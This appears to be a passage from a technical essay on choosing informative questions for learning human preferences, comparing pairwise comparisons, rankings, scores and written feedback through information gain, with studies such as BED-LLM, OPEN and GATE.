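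A direct test would keep an attribute constant in all the training comparisons, then check whether the reward model ranks pairs correctly when the attribute varies. Wang and colleagues' results come close to this: they removed harmful content from their comparisons, yet their best reward model did well on RM-Bench, which includes safety. This suggests that pretrained networks can fill some gaps in the comparisons. However, safety is only one part of that benchmark, and the Llama model they started from may already have learned about safety from its developers' training. People also write a great deal about safety, so this result is weak evidence about attributes that people care about but rarely put into words.

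## Questions that carry more than one bit

The answer to a two-way comparison can carry at most one bit, and choosing better pairs brings it closer to that limit. A question with N possible answers can yield up to log₂ N bits. But questions with more possible answers also take longer to answer and leave more room for mistakes, so the useful measure is how much information a person can provide per minute.

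### Picking the best of several, or ranking them

A person who picks the best of K outcomes gives one of K possible answers, which carries at most log₂ K bits. A full ranking has K! possible answers, so it carries at most log₂(K!) bits. With four outcomes, the limit is 2 bits for picking the best and about 4.6 bits for a full ranking.

The information-gain formula stays the same, except that the entropies cover more answers. Bıyık and colleagues extend the Bradley-Terry model to K outcomes by assuming that the person picks outcome x with probability e^r(x) divided by the sum of e^r over all K outcomes. We can treat a ranking of four outcomes as a series of picks, first the best of the four, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two.

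Suppose four texts have rewards of 0, 1.1, 2.2 and 3.3, and the system has no information about which text has which reward. A person choosing between two texts with adjacent rewards picks the better one 75 percent of the time.

| Question | Ceiling (bits) | Bits after noise | Texts to read | Bits per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare a random two of the four | 1 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Pick the best of four | 2 | 0.72 | 4 | 0.18 |
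| Rank all four | 4.6 | 1.57 | 4 | 0.39 |

If people spend most of their time reading, picking the best of four texts gives no more information per text than comparing pairs. Ranking all four gives about twice as much, because the person reads each text once and uses it in several judgements. Ranking saves little judging, since sorting four items can take five pairwise decisions. The calculation assumes that people rank as carefully as they compare, which is doubtful for four long reports.

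*Active Ordinal Querying for Tuplewise Similarity Learning* (Canal, Fenu and Rozell, 2019) tested rankings with people, who ordered objects by their similarity to a reference object. The system chose each set of objects by information gain. Larger sets led to more efficient learning than sets of three, even after adjusting for size. People also answered them more consistently, and labelling time did not increase excessively. One reason may be that when two objects resemble the reference in different ways, a third can show which kind of resemblance matters. This may help less with preferences, where people bring their own criteria.

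### Scores

A score with 100 possible values can carry at most 6.6 bits, but scores aren't necessarily more informative than comparisons. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) and *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) both explain that the argument for scores, which is that any two can be turned into a comparison by checking which is higher, assumes that both kinds of answer are equally noisy. Across a variety of tasks, the 2014 paper found that scores were often much noisier. Comparisons gave more accurate estimates when their noise was low enough, and people are generally thought to compare faster than they score.

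If the true scores and the rater's errors are both bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 20 points, the rater's score carries ½ log₂(1 + 20²/20²) = 0.5 bits. If the errors had a standard deviation of 5 points instead, it would carry about 2 bits.

A graded comparison, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", is a compromise between a binary choice and a rating of a single response. An answer on the seven-level scale that Wang and colleagues used can carry at most 2.8 bits, and the rater still has the other response as a baseline.

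### Corrections in words

A person can also say what should change. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024), people watched a single robot movement and suggested an improvement, such as moving farther from the stove.

The system learns from this remark that the person would prefer a movement farther from the stove to the one shown, which is an ordinary comparison with an imagined alternative. The person also mentioned the stove instead of, say, the speed, so the distance from the stove is probably the more valuable improvement. If people could ask for more or less of any of ten features, there would be 20 possible remarks, and the expected information from one remark would be at most 4.3 bits.

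The system can interpret such remarks only after training on pairs of movements with descriptions of how they differ. After this training, it matched descriptions to the direction of the difference in 85 percent of new cases in one simulated environment and 83 percent in another. In studies with people, the language method scored 23.9 percent higher on subjective ratings than learning from comparisons did, and it was 11.3 percent more time-efficient. These gains are real but much smaller than the difference in ceilings would suggest.

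### A language model that proposes questions

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, use a language model to propose questions and information gain to choose between them. They tested the system on the game of 20 Questions, in which a player has to identify something with up to 20 yes-or-no questions. If the target is a celebrity, each turn has five steps:

1. The language model lists people who might be the target. The system removes those who conflict with earlier answers and treats the rest as equally likely.
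2. The language model proposes a varied set of questions.
3. For each question and each possible target, the language model gives the probability of each answer. The system uses these probabilities to calculate the expected information gain.
4. The system asks the question with the highest gain.
5. It adds the answer to the history and starts again.

In an example from the paper, asking whether the person is European has an expected information gain of 0.80 bits, while asking whether they prefer thrash metal to death metal has a gain of only 0.01 bits. The answer to the metal question is nearly as hard to predict as the answer to the European one, but almost all of its entropy is noise.

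The experiments covered six language models and 100 targets in each of three categories: animals, celebrities and things. Another copy of the same model answered the questions. The table averages the success rates over all 18 combinations of model and category.

| How the system chose its questions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The language model simply asked | 30% |
| The language model picked from the proposed questions | 39% |
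| Highest entropy of the answer | 58% |
| Information gain, without removing conflicting targets | 27% |
| Information gain, full method | 71% |

Subtracting the noise added 13 percentage points. Keeping the list of targets consistent with the answers mattered even more, because the language models often generated targets that earlier answers had already ruled out.

The game suits questions with one-bit answers, since 20 of them can distinguish about a million targets. A second experiment tested taste in films, which is harder to determine. Each hypothesis was a paragraph describing someone's taste, and the system asked five multiple-choice questions before recommending ten films. Choosing questions by information gain led to higher-rated recommendations than letting the language model choose them itself, while choosing by entropy alone brought no improvement. The advantage was clearest when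 the models asking and answering the questions came from different families. But all 200 users were simulated, and the model that answered for them also rated the films.

### Comparisons that a language model puts into words

In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) tested their system, OPEN, on real people choosing news articles. GPT-4 first lists ten features of articles, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance. OPEN gives each feature a weight, with a wider prior for higher-ranked features, and represents the posterior by a sample of possible weights.

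Each question compares two kinds of article, and each kind has two of the ten features. There are 45 ways to choose two features, which gives 990 possible pairs of kinds, few enough for the system to compare them all by information gain. GPT-4 turns the best pair into an ordinary question with two invented example articles. The system then uses the answer to update the weights by Bayes' rule. To predict a choice between real articles, GPT-4 scores both on the ten features, and the system applies the Bradley-Terry model.

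About 40 people tried each version of the system. They answered questions for five minutes and then chose between articles in 15 pairs from the *New York Times*. The researchers measured how much the system's predictions improved and how quickly. With the same prediction method, questions chosen by information gain did better than pairwise questions that GPT-4 wrote on its own. Results were significantly worse when people interpreted the lists of features without GPT-4's wording.

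In OPEN, people still choose A or B, so each answer gives at most one bit of information. The language model finds features and makes the questions understandable.

Handa and colleagues also had GPT-4 ask open-ended questions, which people answered in their own words. When GPT-4 made the predictions too, they were far better with these questions than with pairwise ones, including those chosen by information gain. OPEN's predictions from pairwise answers were better still, but its reward model cannot use written answers. The experiment therefore does not show how well a system would do if it combined written answers with explicit weights.

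### Asking without calculating

The open-ended questions came from GATE, a method that Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. It tells GPT-4 to ask informative questions, shows it the conversation so far and later has it predict the person's judgements. GATE has no explicit posterior and does not calculate information gain.

In the study, 388 participants used GATE or another method to explain their preferences in one of three areas: which articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a program should accept. Each conversation lasted five minutes. GATE predicted people's judgements better than a paragraph they had written in six of ten settings, or seven when speed also counted. Participants generally found it less mentally demanding than writing the paragraph, and it raised considerations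 they had not thought of.

Open-ended questions also did significantly better for articles than asking people to label existing ones, whether the system chose them at random or for variety. Li and colleagues did not compare GATE with information gain, but they suggest adding explicit measures of uncertainty in future work. Some of Handa and colleagues' participants found the open-ended questions repetitive, and one complained that the chatbot seemed to have its own agenda. A system that tracks its uncertainty should ask fewer repetitive questions.

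### Why the gain from an open question is hard to calculate

In the earlier home-care example, the service's model includes only hours of housework. If the service asks what the client values about the current plan, the client may write "the company". This reply names the missing attribute, even though the client knows nothing about the model. A comparison could not have done this, because the service would already have needed to choose to vary the hours of company.

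The service could not have calculated the value of that reply in advance. Its hypotheses differ only in how much the client values housework, so they all assign the reply "the company" the same probability. The reply therefore adds nothing to the expected information gain, and Bayes' rule would leave the weights unchanged. The useful step is to add a new feature to the model, but the formula has no term for that.

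A fixed list of hypotheses also limits every question's score, because the expected information gain from an answer, however long, cannot exceed the entropy of the probability distribution over the list.

Choudhury and colleagues partly avoid the problem by generating new hypotheses after every answer, so an unexpected attribute can appear in the next list. But their system still chooses each question using the current list. A designer could estimate from earlier conversations how often open questions reveal something new, but not how much the new attribute will matter to this person.

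Open answers are hard to score even when the list is complete. The score sums over every possible answer, and a paragraph-length answer can take astronomically many forms, compared with two for a yes-or-no question. Choudhury and colleagues therefore use only multiple-choice questions, explaining that the entropy of long texts is hard to estimate and that a language model's entropy is usually a poor measure of uncertainty for such texts. Much of that entropy reflects different ways to say the same thing. In theory, the variation in wording cancels when the system subtracts the entropy due to noise. But if the answer has 100 bits of entropy and noise accounts for 95, the gain is 5 bits, and a 5 percent error in estimating the answer's entropy is just as large.

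A system could sort written replies into, say, 20 categories and calculate the information gain from the category alone. This makes the calculation easy, but it again limits the gain, here to 4.3 bits per reply, and puts every unexpected reply under "other".

Work from 2026 mostly uses closed sets. *VISTA* (2026) chooses survey questions by how much they are expected to reveal about a person's answers to other questions, and stops when it has enough information. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) simulates how language models select what information to seek, but deliberately excludes written answers and an unlimited range of topics.

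In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), a human annotator saw pairs of questions and judged which would better narrow down a list of candidates. The annotator agreed with a normalised version of expected information gain in 153 of 200 pairs (76.5 percent). This is evidence that the score measures how well a question narrows a known list, but the comparison did not test whether it also favours questions that would reveal something missing from the list.

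### Stated reasons and actual choices

One objection to asking people for reasons is that they may not know why they choose as they do. In Li and colleagues' email task, one participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. Handa and colleagues asked participants to rank the ten features of articles by importance, and these rankings predicted the participants' choices poorly.

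People may have been right about what mattered to them despite the second result. A ranking leaves out how much more one feature matters than the next, so the researchers filled in the weights with a simple formula. When they reduced OPEN's learned weights to a ranking, its predictions also got worse. In the email example, the person seems more likely to have forgotten an exception than to have been wrong about a preference.

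Unreliable reasons can still be informative. Suppose one of ten features drives a person's choice, and the person names the right one 70 percent of the time and otherwise names one of the other nine at random. The answer carries 1.5 bits, more than a perfectly reliable answer to a two-way comparison. Systematic errors are more serious because asking again does not correct them. For example, people might say that they read the news for science and politics but mostly choose celebrity gossip.

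Reasons are therefore better for discovering attributes than for setting their weights. Once the client has mentioned company, the service can add it as an attribute and offer a choice between an extra hour of company and an extra hour of housework. If the client keeps choosing housework, the service should set the weights from those choices rather than from the stated reason, provided the client understood both options.
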